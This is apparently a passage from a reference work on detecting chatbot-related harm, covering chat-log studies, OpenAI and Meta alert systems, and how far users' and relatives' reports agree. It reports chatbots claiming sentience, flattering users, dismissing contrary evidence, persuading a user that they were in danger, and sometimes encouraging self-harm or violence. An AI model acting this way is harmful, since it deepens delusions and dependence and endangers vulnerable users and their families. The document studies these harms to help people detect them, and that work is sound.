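
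The counsellor has learned about the chatbot and that Owen's loneliness may have come before it. He asks whether Owen has tried to stop earlier at night, what happened when he did, and whether he has thought about killing himself. Owen says no to the last question. Owen already knows that Juno is not real, so he will probably not come back if the counsellor spends the rest of the meeting explaining it. Namvarpour and colleagues found that users could still feel guilt, grief or a sense of obligation towards a companion they knew was artificial.

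Under Pennsylvania's guidance, the school would contact the family and suggest they speak to a doctor or the school's mental health staff. This can also fail if Owen's mother hears "he talks to an app" and feels relieved, as Megan Garcia did, or if she takes his phone away that evening and leaves him with nobody to talk to. The counsellor can make both reactions less likely by describing the lost sleep and lost friends before he mentions the app, and by agreeing with her on what to try first.

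Ms Reyes may hear nothing more, because the counsellor has to protect Owen's privacy. She could easily take the silence to mean the problem is over. Without giving details, the counsellor can tell her to keep noting when Owen is late or asleep and to report again in three weeks.

If Owen had a new baby in the house and an evening job, he could have fallen asleep in the same lessons, missed the same homework and left the same team while using ChatGPT only for outlines. Ms Reyes would have written the same notes, and she would have been just as right to send them.

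## What do chat logs and automatic alerts add?

Owen's chat logs would have answered the questions Ms Reyes's notes left open. A log can show who first raised an idea, how often the chatbot agreed with it and when the tone changed. Users may not remember these things accurately, and relatives seldom see them. Some companies also scan conversations automatically and alert a parent or friend. These alerts mostly concern suicide and self-harm, and none covers delusions, dependence or social withdrawal.

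### What 19 users' logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* is the largest close reading of such logs so far. Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from 19 people through their own survey and the Human Line Project, leaving out logs that showed no sign of delusion. Journalists had investigated several of the cases, and their reporting matched the logs.

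There were too many messages to label by hand, so the researchers used Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote 28 definitions, called codes, of things a user or chatbot might do, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient. The model read each message along with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well a code fitted. Most codes needed a score of at least 7 to count as a match, while those about suicide and violence needed at least 9.

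Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Both figures are averages across participants, so the person who supplied 31% of all the messages does not dominate them. Chatbots praised or encouraged the user in 65% of their messages. Because most of the users' messages showed no delusional thinking, a partner who glanced at a single one would probably have seen something ordinary.

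The order of events is often more informative than the percentages. One user began by writing a screenplay with the chatbot, grew attached to a recurring character, and fell in love after the chatbot wrote love letters. Another started with career advice and ended up planning a wedding to a character the chatbot was playing. A third showed the chatbot articles, and accounts from people they knew, that cast doubt on its sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that their discovery had put them in danger. The people who supplied the evidence would probably have known only that it had no effect.

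Moore and colleagues also found that after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations went on more than twice as long as they otherwise did from the same point. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, they went on more than 50% longer. These are correlations, and a user who is already absorbed may both talk longer and invite such messages.

The users wrote 69 messages about suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in response to 56.4% of them, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in response to 9.9%. Users also wrote 82 messages about violence towards others, and the paper gives two different figures for how often the chatbot encouraged it, 17% and a third. Only three participants wrote five or more messages about suicide, and only two wrote that many about violence, so these percentages reflect conversations with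 a handful of people.

### Why the codes cannot identify a delusional conversation

The researchers checked Gemini's labels against the majority view of three human raters on 560 messages. Agreement was moderate (kappa = 0.566), only slightly lower than the raters' agreement with one another (0.613). Gemini's errors were mostly false positives. The raters rejected 116 of the 299 matches it reported (39%).

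Half of the 560 messages came from those Gemini had already marked as matches, which made real examples unusually common. Gemini had marked 49 of the other 280, which were drawn at random, and the raters rejected 30 of those 49 (61%). As with the screening questions for patients, a larger share of positive results is wrong when real cases are rarer.

Agreement was 0.886 for the code that marks chatbots' claims of sentience but only 0.40 for the one that marks users' delusional thinking, where the raters rejected four of 12 matches. The 21.2% figure for sentience claims is therefore more reliable than the 15.5% figure for delusional thinking, though the researchers checked each code on just 20 messages.

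Moore and colleagues warn that their codes describe what happened in these 19 cases and cannot classify a log as delusional or not. They had no logs from people who stayed well, and many of the codes would also fit the logs of a novelist or someone who tells a chatbot it is a good friend. They recommend the tool only for broad statistics or for choosing messages for a person to read. The tool is free to download, but a father who ran his daughter's log through it would have nothing to compare the resulting percentages with.

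### Who influenced whom

Families may disagree about whether the chatbot put an idea into someone's head or only repeated it back. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same 19 people's logs to study this. They labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion, then built a statistical model that predicts the next label from the earlier ones. For a user's message, the model can be written as:

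log-odds of endorsing a delusion = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here α is the user's starting level, z₁ is a running total of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and z₂ is the same for the user's. Each message counts for less with every turn. β₁ and β₂ measure how strongly the two totals affect what the user writes next. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages.

The model fitted the logs much worse when the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user, so mere echoing by the chatbot does not explain these conversations well. A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot (a coefficient of 5.68, against 1.25 for the chatbot's effect on the user), but that effect halved within about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user faded more slowly and was the larger of the two after about two turns.

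The greatest influence overall was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones. On average, they roughly tripled the odds that it would endorse a delusion again. Usually, the user caused a sudden rise in delusional content and the chatbot then kept it going. One relative could therefore be right that the user started it, and another that the chatbot encouraged him.

If a chatbot's own earlier messages sustain a delusion, starting a new conversation might weaken it. That did not work for one user in the study, who pasted the same ritual message into many conversations to bring back the personality they knew.

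Better prediction does not prove causation. A sleepless night could make a user's messages stranger for hours even if the chatbot had no effect, and the log would not show why. The model also relies on the same imperfect labels, and the study did not test what happens when a chatbot disagrees. Mehta and colleagues say their method is unfit for diagnosing patients, deciding which to see first, screening the public or automatically restricting accounts.

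### What a log leaves out

A log may be incomplete. Five of the 19 participants sent a single conversation. Eight sent files without usable dates and times, so a reader could not tell whether the user was typing during the day or at night. Users can also delete conversations, open a second account or switch to another company's chatbot.

Even an intact ChatGPT log can mislead, because ChatGPT stores a new branch of the conversation each time the user edits a message or asks for a different answer. Moore and colleagues had to choose one branch and ignore the others. Someone who reads only one branch might see the chatbot agree with the user at once and not know that the user had already rejected three more sceptical answers.

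Chat logs do not directly record sleep, work or family life. A gap between 3 a.m. and 8 a.m. shows that the user was not typing, but he may have been lying awake. If he writes that his wife supports his plan, the reader cannot confirm this from the log. A psychiatrist cannot judge danger from the text alone. Morrin and colleagues point out that some of the highest-risk patients say the least, while others with disorganised, hard-to-follow thoughts may pose no risk to anyone. They want clinicians to collect logs that patients agree to donate and to link those logs to hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm.

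Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where the woman who hoped to reach her dead brother was treated, have planned a study of this kind with Stanford University. According to López González, they will compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. Karthik Sarma hopes to find markers in the logs that could predict an acute crisis. Companies might then use the markers to restrict someone's access or alert a child's parents. Sarma says researchers need data before anyone can decide when a company should step in.

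The study would supply the medical records that Moore and colleagues lacked, though it would still need logs from heavy users who are well.

### How OpenAI arrived at 0.07%

OpenAI has access to far more conversations than any researcher. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company wrote detailed descriptions of how such signs appear in a conversation, had outside experts review the descriptions, and measured how often the signs occurred in ChatGPT use.

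The result is based on text, and no clinician examined the users. OpenAI's announcement gives no sample size, margin of error or error rate. The company calls the figure an initial estimate that may change substantially as its methods and users change.

Because these signs are so rare, even a small error rate can greatly distort the count. Suppose the 0.07% is simply the share of 800 million users whom the system flagged, or 560,000 people. If the system wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 unaffected users, about 400,000 of those flags would be false and 160,000 correct. If it also missed half of the users who showed signs, the true number would be about 320,000. These error rates are invented, but OpenAI acknowledges the problem and says it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

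The figure also covers a single week. If most episodes last a few weeks, different people will show signs in March and in September, and the total for a year will be much higher than 0.07%. Sharma and colleagues report severe distortion of reality in 0.076% of conversations with Claude. That is a share of conversations rather than users, so its closeness to 0.07% is not evidence that either figure is accurate.

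OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that about the same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company was therefore looking for possible psychosis and dependence by October 2025, but it does not alert anyone outside the company to either.

### Who gets an alert, and about what

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that a parent and a teenager link their accounts. Either can end the link at any time, and the parent is notified if the teenager does. When the company's systems detect a possible danger, trained reviewers look at the conversation and alert the parent if they find a serious concern about self-harm, or behaviour that suggests an eating disorder.

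In July 2026 OpenAI added a third kind of alert, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*. The company now notifies parents if it bans a linked account over violent threats or acts. OpenAI says it does not intend this to apply to fiction, gaming or general anger.

A parent who gets an alert learns the type of concern but does not see the conversation. A mother may find out that her son has possibly written about hurting himself, but she still has to ask him what he wrote, what ChatGPT replied and how long it had been going on.

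OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, launched in May, that lets adult users name one other adult as a contact, who has a week to accept. If the automatic system detects a serious concern about suicide or self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Reviewers then read the exchange, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message with no details of the chat.

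Unlike with parental controls, a user can choose a trusted contact while he is well and benefit later, when he might not ask for help. But he can remove the contact at any time, and a man who has begun to suspect his wife may remove her. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the feature works only on personal accounts, so it doesn't cover conversations in an employer's or university's workspace.

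Meta began sending similar alerts in July 2026. According to its *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress*, Meta will notify parents who use Instagram's supervision tools if their teenager discusses suicide or self-harm with its chatbot, Meta AI. The News International's *Meta to alert parents if teens discuss self-harm with AI* (2026) reports that the alerts cover chats on Instagram, Facebook and Meta Horizon, and extend an earlier system that detected worrying searches. Meta is also developing alerts for first responders when someone seems to be at imminent risk of suicide.

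| System | Who is told | What triggers an alert | When nobody is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT parental controls | One parent or guardian | Serious concern about self-harm, signs of an eating disorder, or a ban over violence | The teenager has no linked account, or ends the link |
| ChatGPT Trusted Contact | One adult whom the user chose | Serious concern about suicide | The user never named a contact, or removed them |
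| Meta AI alerts | Parents who use supervision tools | Talk of suicide or self-harm | The parents have not set up supervision |

These systems are most useful for detecting suicidal thoughts, which are hard for observers to see. An alert might have reached Adam Raine's family in time for them to intervene, though nobody can know.

The alerts add almost nothing for the other harms in this reference. Neither the 13-year-old's late nights and apparent supernatural powers nor James's plan to free ChatGPT would have set one off.

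False alarms may be one reason for the gap. A system that looked for grand missions and secret powers would also flag fantasy writers, gamers and religious believers. A mistaken alert about delusions could make a family doubt someone who is well, whereas a mistaken alert about suicide usually leads to an awkward conversation. Even a correct alert about delusions could convince a frightened user that the company and his relatives really are watching him.

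### How often alerts are wrong

Neither OpenAI nor Meta appears to have published the share of its alerts that are false, or the share of teenagers in danger whom it misses. OpenAI says in the Swedish announcement of its parental controls, *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), that it will sometimes raise an alarm when there is no real danger, and that it prefers this to staying silent. That is reasonable when a life may be at stake, but it does not help parents judge how worried to be about an alert.

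The closest evidence comes from the 19 logs, in which two of the researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged as suicidal (85%) but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent (62%). All of these users had reported psychological harm, so a larger share of the flags would probably be wrong among ordinary teenagers.

Human reviewers can remove many of those errors. Suppose that a company monitors 100,000 teenagers and that 150 of them are planning suicide, the same 0.15% that OpenAI estimated for all its users. The other numbers in this example are invented. If the automatic system finds 80% of the 150 and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other teenagers, it will flag 619 for review, of whom 120 are in danger. If the reviewers then dismiss nine in ten of the false flags and one in ten of the real ones, 158 families will get an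 alert, and about two-thirds of the alerts will be right. But the families of 42 of the 150 teenagers in danger won't get one.

Parents who get no alert should therefore take little comfort from that. Their teenager may have written about suicide in a way the system missed, used another chatbot, or told no one at all. Parents who do get an alert need to be ready to talk with their teenager, and Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) describes knowing that Meta's tool exists as "just the first step".

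School monitoring software typically scans what pupils type on school devices or accounts and flags worrying passages for a member of staff. It misses whatever pupils type on their own phones and accounts. In Los Angeles, where chatbots are blocked on district devices, there should be few chatbot conversations left to scan.

Much schoolwork could also trigger false alarms. A pupil who asks a chatbot why Romeo and Juliet kill themselves may use many of the same words as a pupil in danger. Before buying an alert system, a school could ask the vendor how many alerts other schools received in a year, how many of those staff found to be groundless, and who reads alerts that arrive at night or on weekends.

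## How reliable is an observer's report compared with the user's own?

Most families have no chat log or alert, so they rely on what they notice and what the user tells them, which often conflict. Nobody has yet had a clinician establish who is right when users and observers disagree about chatbot-related harm. The nearest evidence comes from childhood emotional problems, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), excessive gaming, schizophrenia and dementia, where researchers have long questioned both patients and their relatives. Neither group is always more reliable. Relatives can predict dementia better than patients can, while teenagers report worries that their parents do not see.

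### Agreement is not accuracy

A user and an observer can agree and both be wrong. A husband and wife may both say that he chats for an hour a day when the log shows four hours. Two people can also disagree without either being wrong. Giannakopoulos and Prassou (2026), in *Cross-Informant Agreement and Discrepancies in ADHD Assessment During Adolescence*, point out that people see the same adolescent in different settings. A boy may concentrate at home but not in class, so his mother and his teacher should give different answers.

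Researchers measure agreement in several ways, and the measure they choose can change the conclusion. A correlation (r) shows how closely one person's ratings rise and fall with another's. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. If every mother in a study put her daughter's chatbot use at exactly two hours a day more than the daughter did, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though no mother and daughter gave the same number.

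An intraclass correlation can take that two-hour gap into account. The version that tests for exact agreement is:

ICC = σ²ₚ / (σ²ₚ + σ²ᵣ + σ²ₑ)

Here σ²ₚ is the variation between the people being rated, σ²ᵣ is the variation from one group of raters scoring higher than the other, and σ²ₑ is the remaining variation. The mothers' extra two hours would increase σ²ᵣ and bring the result below 1. *Ask autistic adolescents too* (Mattern, Roisman and Scherf, 2026) classifies values under 0.5 as poor and values over 0.9 as excellent.

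The same statistic can show how consistent one person's ratings are over time. Mattern and colleagues had 40 autistic adolescents and their parents rate the adolescents' social skills twice, two or three months apart. The adolescents' two sets of ratings matched better (0.73) than the parents' did (0.52), although some researchers had dismissed such adolescents as unreliable. With only 40 pairs, the difference could be due to chance. Consistent ratings can also be wrong, since a user with a fixed delusion would deny being ill every time.

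Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance when answers fall into categories, such as yes and no. For example, in *Parent–child discrepancies in screening for Internet Gaming Disorder*, Tateno, Shimode and colleagues (2026) asked 58 patients aged 10–18 at Japanese psychiatric clinics nine yes-or-no questions about gaming, and asked a parent of each patient matching questions. Five or more yes answers counted as a positive result.

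| | Child positive | Child negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent positive | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Parent negative | 1 | 33 | 34 |
| Total | 5 | 53 | 58 |

Parent and child gave the same result in 37 of the 58 pairs, so the observed agreement is 37/58 = 0.638. To find the agreement expected by chance, multiply the two shares of positive results, multiply the two shares of negative results, and add the products:

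(24/58 × 5/58) + (34/58 × 53/58) = 0.571

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

κ = (0.638 − 0.571) / (1 − 0.571) = 0.16

Parents and children agreed nearly two-thirds of the time on whether the child was above the cut-off, but they would have agreed almost as often by chance, given how often each put the child above it. Their total scores correlated at 0.61, so they largely agreed on which children had more problems. But the parents gave higher scores (an average of 3.8 against 2.7), and many pairs were on opposite sides of the cut-off.

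Kappa can also make agreement about rare problems look worse than it is. Suppose that among 100 parent-child pairs, both people report a problem in one pair, only the parent does in four, only the child does in four, and neither does in the other 91. They agree 92% of the time, yet kappa is again 0.16, because they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance. Some researchers use an adjusted kappa to remove this effect, but it gives a lot of weight to pairs in which neither person reported anything. Severe chatbot-related harm is probably rare, so researchers who compare reports of it this way should publish the full table of counts, not just one coefficient.

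### Parents and children on worry, friends and attention

In *Patterns of agreement between children and parents in SDQ subscales*, one of the larger comparisons, Keller, Langmeyer and colleagues (2026) analysed answers to the 25-item Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire from 5,224 adolescents aged 11–17 in Germany and their parents, mostly mothers. The adolescents reported more difficulties than their parents did (an average total of 9.63 against 7.10), and the totals correlated at 0.55.

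Parents and adolescents agreed better on what a parent can see or hear about. The adjusted kappa was 0.78 for being bullied and 0.76 for having a good friend, but only 0.19 for worrying a lot. That gap is partly due to how few adolescents were bullied or friendless. The ordinary correlations were closer together, at 0.44 for bullying, 0.31 for having a good friend and 0.27 for worries. The adjusted kappa can be misleading on its own. For fighting, it was also 0.78, but the correlation was only 0.10. Most pairs agreed that there was no fighting, but when one person reported it, the other often did not.

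Parents sometimes reported more distress than their children did. Keller and colleagues sorted parent-child pairs by their answers about emotional problems, and found that mainly the child reported distress in 15.8% of pairs and mainly the parent did in 14.7%. Few pairs differed in the same direction on most subjects, so a mother who was wrong about her son's temper should not be dismissed as alarmist about his friends for that reason.

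These results suggest that, when judging harm from chatbots, a parent's report that a daughter has stopped seeing friends deserves more weight than a parent's report that she isn't worried. But the German families answered between 2014 and 2017, nobody checked whose answers were right, and chatbot conversations are easier to hide than bullying.

*The role of smartphones in adolescent-parent discrepancy in reporting adolescents' internalizing problems* (Carvalho, Koss and Ravindran, 2025) compares parents' and children's yearly answers to the same six questions about anxiety, low mood and withdrawal, using data on nearly 12,000 American children. From about the age of 12, parents reported fewer problems than their children did, and the gap grew. The gap appeared in the years after a child got a smartphone, and children who never got one did not show this pattern. The phone may not be the cause,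 because families who delay buying one may also talk more. Still, it is reasonable to expect a similar gap when a teenager starts confiding in a chatbot.

Agreement can be much worse once the child has grown up. In *Associations of Anxiety and Depression and Hypomanic Traits with Self-Informant Discrepancies* (Song, Li and Xu, 2026), psychiatrists in Chengdu separately interviewed 217 adults newly diagnosed with ADHD and one parent of each. The intraclass correlations between their ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.29. Agreement was best on childhood hyperactivity, which the parents would have seen at home, and worst on how much the patient was struggling as an adult. 84% of patients rated their adult inattention as more severe than their parents did, and 5% rated it as less severe.

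These coefficients would be low even if the parents were fairly good observers. All 217 people had ADHD, so they varied less than people in general do, which reduces σ²ₚ. The patients had also come to a clinic for an assessment and had good reason to describe every symptom, whereas a chatbot user who sees nothing wrong has little reason to report any. But in both cases, a parent who speaks to a grown-up son once a week is a weak source on how he is coping.

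Two adults who know the same young person may agree no better than an adult and the young person do. Giannakopoulos and Prassou combined studies of adolescents with possible ADHD and found an average correlation of 0.33 between caregivers and adolescents on inattention, and of 0.29 between caregivers and teachers. The results varied so much that another study of caregivers and adolescents could plausibly find anything from −0.07 to 0.64. If a teacher is worried about a pupil's chatbot use and his parents are not, the disagreement is roughly what one would expect from people who see him in different places, and is not a reason for either to drop the matter.

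### Gaming and the question of when use becomes a problem

Gaming is a closer comparison for dependence on a chatbot, because families also argue about when an absorbing pastime has gone too far. Tateno and colleagues found that parents and children reported almost the same hours of play, about four a day on weekdays. Yet the answers of 24 parents scored above the cut-off, compared with those of only five children. The researchers suggest that children judge gaming by how much they enjoy it, while parents judge it by missed homework and family rows. No clinician assessed the gaming independently, so it is unclear whether the parents exaggerated or the children played it down.

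Other researchers have made different assumptions about whose report is more accurate. In *Estimated Prevalence of Unreported IGD Cases*, a study of German adolescents in outpatient psychotherapy, 14.0% had a gaming disorder according to their parents and 4.0% according to themselves. The researchers thought the true rate was probably in between. In *Symptoms of Internet Gaming Disorder in Youth*, researchers interviewed only the young people because they expected parents to underreport the problem. They reasoned that gamers often deceive their parents about how much they play, and that parents can easily miss feelings like craving and loss of control.

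The user and the observer could each be right about different symptoms. A parent, for example, may overrate the harm to schoolwork and underrate the craving. Morrin and colleagues' finding from 185 accounts of chatbot-related harm would fit this, since users described compulsive use far more often than relatives did.

Parents' estimates of hours may also be inaccurate, even when they agree with the child's. Carvalho and colleagues cite a check of 67 young people whose devices recorded their screen time. The young people's estimates correlated with the recordings at 0.49, while their parents' estimates correlated at 0.10, which is too low to distinguish from no relationship in a group of that size. A father who says his son is on ChatGPT six hours a day may therefore be far off, and the phone's record of screen time would be better evidence than either person's estimate.

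### Dementia, where relatives can do better

Dementia damages self-awareness and, as one would expect, makes an observer's report more reliable than the person's own. Researchers can also test the accuracy of such reports by waiting to see who develops dementia. Gao, Zaninotto and Steptoe (2026), in *Associations of self- and informant-reported functional impairment with cognitive performance*, used data on 1,050 older people in England, each of whom had named someone who knew them well. Of the 961 who did not yet have dementia, 101 developed it over about the next six years.

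When the relative or friend reported trouble with complex everyday tasks, such as handling small sums of money, the person was about five times as likely to develop dementia (hazard ratio 5.00, 95% confidence interval 2.40 to 10.43). People's own reports of such trouble did not predict dementia once Gao and colleagues adjusted for age, wealth, health and similar factors. Reports from people in daily contact also matched memory and reasoning test results better than reports from those in less frequent contact.

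However, only the relatives were asked about the older person's memory for recent events and ability to find the way around familiar streets. In an American study, *Examining the role of participant and study partner report*, both groups filled in the same questionnaire, and the relatives' advantage was small (hazard ratios of 2.52 for relatives' reports and 2.03 for participants' own). The relatives in the English study may therefore have seemed better observers partly because they were asked better questions. A clinician would create the same advantage by asking a wife about her husband's sleep, spending and missed meals, but asking him only whether he has a problem.

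Relatives also raise many false alarms. Chingono, Creavin and colleagues (2025), in *Informant accuracy of IQCODE, AD8 and GPCOGi for diagnosis of dementia*, studied people over 70 in south-west England who had gone to their doctor with concerns about their memory or thinking. Someone close to each person filled in three questionnaires, and a specialist then made the diagnosis. On the IQCODE, which compares the person with ten years earlier, these observers flagged 95% of the people with dementia but correctly cleared only 38% of the others. Many of the others had a milder impairment that the observers had noticed, but the observers also flagged 21 of the 45 people whose thinking was normal.

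The observer's relationship to the patient seemed to matter, though the groups were small. Sons and daughters flagged every person with dementia but cleared only 25% of those without it. Friends cleared 79%, or 11 of 14 people. Chingono and colleagues conclude that these questionnaires are useful for ruling out dementia but not for confirming it.

A relative's alarm about a chatbot user may likewise be a reason to look further, not a diagnosis. A relative's reassurance is probably worth less for a chatbot user than for someone who may have dementia. Relatives can notice memory loss in everyday life, but James did not tell his friends about his plan to free ChatGPT. Even in Alzheimer's disease, observers depend on visible change. *Differential Patterns of Domain-Specific Cognitive Complaints and Awareness* found that relatives' reports distinguished most stages of the disease well but could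 not identify people who had its early biological signs and still performed normally. Dementia also develops over years, so families have time to notice how the person has changed, which they do not have when a delusion forms within days.

### Early signs of psychotic relapse

Schizophrenia is the nearest comparison for delusional reinforcement. For *Relapse in schizophrenia* (1980), Herz and Melville interviewed 145 patients and 80 family members about the period before a relapse. Most people in both groups remembered early signs, including poor sleep, poor concentration, loss of appetite and low mood. According to *The nature of relapse in schizophrenia* (Emsley, Chiliza and colleagues, 2013), 68% of the relatives and about half of the patients said the first noticeable symptoms appeared at least a week before the relapse. The same paper reviews another study, in which 75% of relatives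 had noticed changes two to four weeks before a relapse.

These people already knew that a relapse had followed, and predicting one is harder. *Developing a Hypothetical Implementation Framework of Expectations for Monitoring Early Signs* cites a review of how well early signs predicted relapse. Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 80% across studies, with a median of 61%, and specificity ranged from 38% to 100%, with a median of 81%. So a typical system missed about four in ten relapses and raised a false alarm for about one in five people who stayed well. These figures are for monitoring by clinical services, and relatives working alone might do better or worse.

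Most people who notice a chatbot-related delusion will be seeing psychosis for the first time, which should make them slower to recognise it. In interviews for *Perception of risk of relapse among patients with first episode*, families were confused and overwhelmed at first, but recognised the warning signs faster and more accurately after one relapse. But many patients with schizophrenia can report the early signs themselves. A user who is losing sleep and struggling to concentrate may still be able to say so in the first week, before he becomes convinced that he doesn't need sleep.

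### How observers go wrong

Relatives who know that someone relapsed may remember the preceding weeks differently. Emsley and colleagues asked caregivers after a relapse when the first recognisable symptoms had appeared, and the average answer was 16 days before. But they found no gradual worsening in the clinic records, and the patients had still been in remission at the visit before the relapse. The caregivers may have been right, since the visits were infrequent and the rating scales might have missed subtle changes. They may also have reinterpreted a bad night or a strange remark once they knew about the relapse. If a sister texted "he's being weird again" on 3 March, that message is better evidence of how he was then than what she remembers in June.

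Observers' own state of mind can affect what they report. Chingono and colleagues cite a study in which wives who were more anxious or depressed rated their husbands' thinking as more impaired. The anxious wives may have judged more harshly, or their husbands may really have been worse and made them anxious. Cause and effect are even harder to separate when the couple is quarrelling. A woman who is leaving her husband may call his evenings with ChatGPT an addiction because she is angry, or she may be leaving because he is addicted. Checkable facts, such as missed shifts or an overdrawn account, are less affected by the observer's feelings than words like "obsessed".

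Someone who finds it pathetic to talk to a machine may count any attachment to a chatbot as dependence. Nobody appears to have measured how much this distorts reports about chatbot users, but the gaming studies show how two people can agree on the facts and disagree about whether they amount to a problem. An observer could ask whether she would be as worried if the user spent those hours on the phone to a friend. The comparison has limits, because most friends would eventually object to a delusion or end the call to sleep.

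News coverage can make families quicker to worry. When the World Health Organization added gaming disorder to its classification of diseases, the Japanese media covered it heavily, and Tateno and colleagues say that many parents came to see long hours of play as a possible mental illness. News stories about "AI psychosis" could likewise lead a woman whose husband has just taken up meditation and ChatGPT to see these as signs of a possible mental illness. Such stories can also help people recognize a real problem, as they did with James and the Danish student. It would help to ask a relative whether she noticed the change before or after she read about such cases.

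Observers also guess at feelings from behaviour. A man who sees his wife smiling at her phone at midnight may conclude that she is in love with a chatbot, when she may be using it to write a comic novel. Missing distress is at least as dangerous, because a teenager who seems calm may be desperate. A description of behaviour, such as "She was typing until three and cried when I came in", is more useful to a clinician than a conclusion such as "she's in love with it", and lets the clinician consider other explanations.

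### How users go wrong

There is direct evidence that people misjudge their own chatbot use. For *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), Cheng, Lam and colleagues asked 52 people to rank the ways they used AI for personal questions, then had software classify 140,834 messages from their chat histories. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent use. Asking the AI to make a decision came third in their rankings but first in the logs. Asking it to help them reason through questions of right and wrong came second in their rankings but next to last in the logs.

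Participants mostly erred by seeing themselves as more independent than they were. When asking for a judgement or a decision was among a person's three most frequent uses, the person ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for uses in which the person did more of the thinking. After seeing the analysis, 51 of the 52 participants accepted it as accurate, including one who wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!"

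Some of the mismatch may be because participants understood the categories differently from the software. The participants also had not been harmed and, unlike someone with a delusion, they readily accepted the analysis. The study does not show that an observer would have done better. A husband watching his wife type cannot tell whether she is asking for a decision or for help making one. The log was more accurate than the user on this point, and the user would probably be more accurate than her husband.

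Users can exaggerate as well as minimise. In the Chengdu study, the more anxious patients were, the further their ratings of their own hyperactivity and impulsiveness exceeded their parents' ratings. Song and colleagues suggest that anxiety makes people watch themselves closely and overestimate their symptoms, though anxious people may also have more difficulties that their parents do not see. An anxious student who reads about AI psychosis could start to fear that a few late-night chatbot conversations have damaged her mind. Her report would be a false alarm about delusions, but it would still be good evidence of her anxiety.

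Other users know the truth and conceal it, and a better questionnaire does little about that.

### Combining the two reports

Since users and observers make different mistakes, using both their reports should help. Keller and colleagues cite an earlier study in which profiles built from parents' and adolescents' answers together predicted psychiatric diagnoses and use of mental health services better than profiles built from either's answers alone. How much using both reports helps depends on the rule for combining them.

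Suppose that users' self-reports identify 40% of those who are harmed and correctly clear 95% of those who are not, and that relatives' reports identify 70% and clear 85%. These figures are only for illustration. A clinician could act if *either* person reports harm, or only if *both* do. If the two people's errors are independent, the either rule misses a harmed user only when both fail to report the harm, and clears an unharmed user only when both correctly say that nothing is wrong:

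- Sensitivity = 1 − (0.60 × 0.30) = 82%
- Specificity = 0.95 × 0.85 = 81%

The both rule finds a harmed user only when both report the harm, and raises a false alarm only when both are mistaken:

- Sensitivity = 0.40 × 0.70 = 28%
- Specificity = 1 − (0.05 × 0.15) = 99%

| Rule | Harmed users found, out of 100 | Unharmed users wrongly flagged, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report alone | 40 | 5 |
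| Relative's report alone | 70 | 15 |
| Either | 82 | 19 |
| Both | 28 | 1 |

The share of alarms that are correct would also depend on how common harm is, as with any screening test.

In real families the errors are unlikely to be independent. A man who hides his chatbot use from his doctor probably hides it from his wife too, so neither his report nor hers would reveal it. A wife may know only what her husband has told her, in which case her report adds no new information. A couple who have read the same alarming article may both mistake a harmless habit for an illness. In the extreme case, every harmed user who reports the harm also has a relative who reports it. The either rule would then find 70 of the 100 harmed users, no more than the relatives found alone, and the both rule would find 40.

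The two reports can also miss different cases. A user who has lost insight will not report a delusion that is obvious to his wife, while a user who has tried and failed to cut down may report a dependence that his wife has never noticed. If the two reports had the smallest overlap consistent with these figures, accepting a report from either person would identify all 100 harmed users, while requiring both would identify only 10. A clinic could learn which pattern applies by recording both answers for each patient and the result of a later full assessment.

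The either rule, which counts a problem as present if either the user or the observer reports it, suits decisions in which a false alarm does little harm, such as whether to ask more questions or arrange an appointment. It is also the right rule for suicidal thoughts. If either the patient or a relative reports them and the other denies them, the clinician should carry out a risk assessment, even though some of these alarms will be false.

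The "both" rule looks better suited to steps that could do real damage if mistaken, such as changing a diagnosis or restricting someone's access to a service he relies on. It would spare nearly all the unharmed users but miss 72 of the 100 who are harmed. It works especially badly for psychosis, because a patient without insight will not confirm what his family says, however ill he becomes. For a serious decision about such a patient, a clinician needs a different second source, such as a mental state examination, a blood test or the chat log, and should not wait for him to agree.

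## When is it right for an observer to ask, look, tell others or step in?

The more an action takes from the user, the stronger the observer's reason for it needs to be. Mild concern is enough to justify a question, because the user can decline to answer. Reading the user's conversations reduces their privacy, and telling other people about them reduces it further. Cutting off the user's access or detaining them in hospital restricts their freedom. Hardly anyone has studied these choices with chatbot users, so most of the guidance comes from medical confidentiality, mental health law and school safeguarding.

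### Asking

Asking gives the user a chance to explain before anyone acts on a guess. It also shows respect by taking his account seriously, even if he is wrong about part of it.

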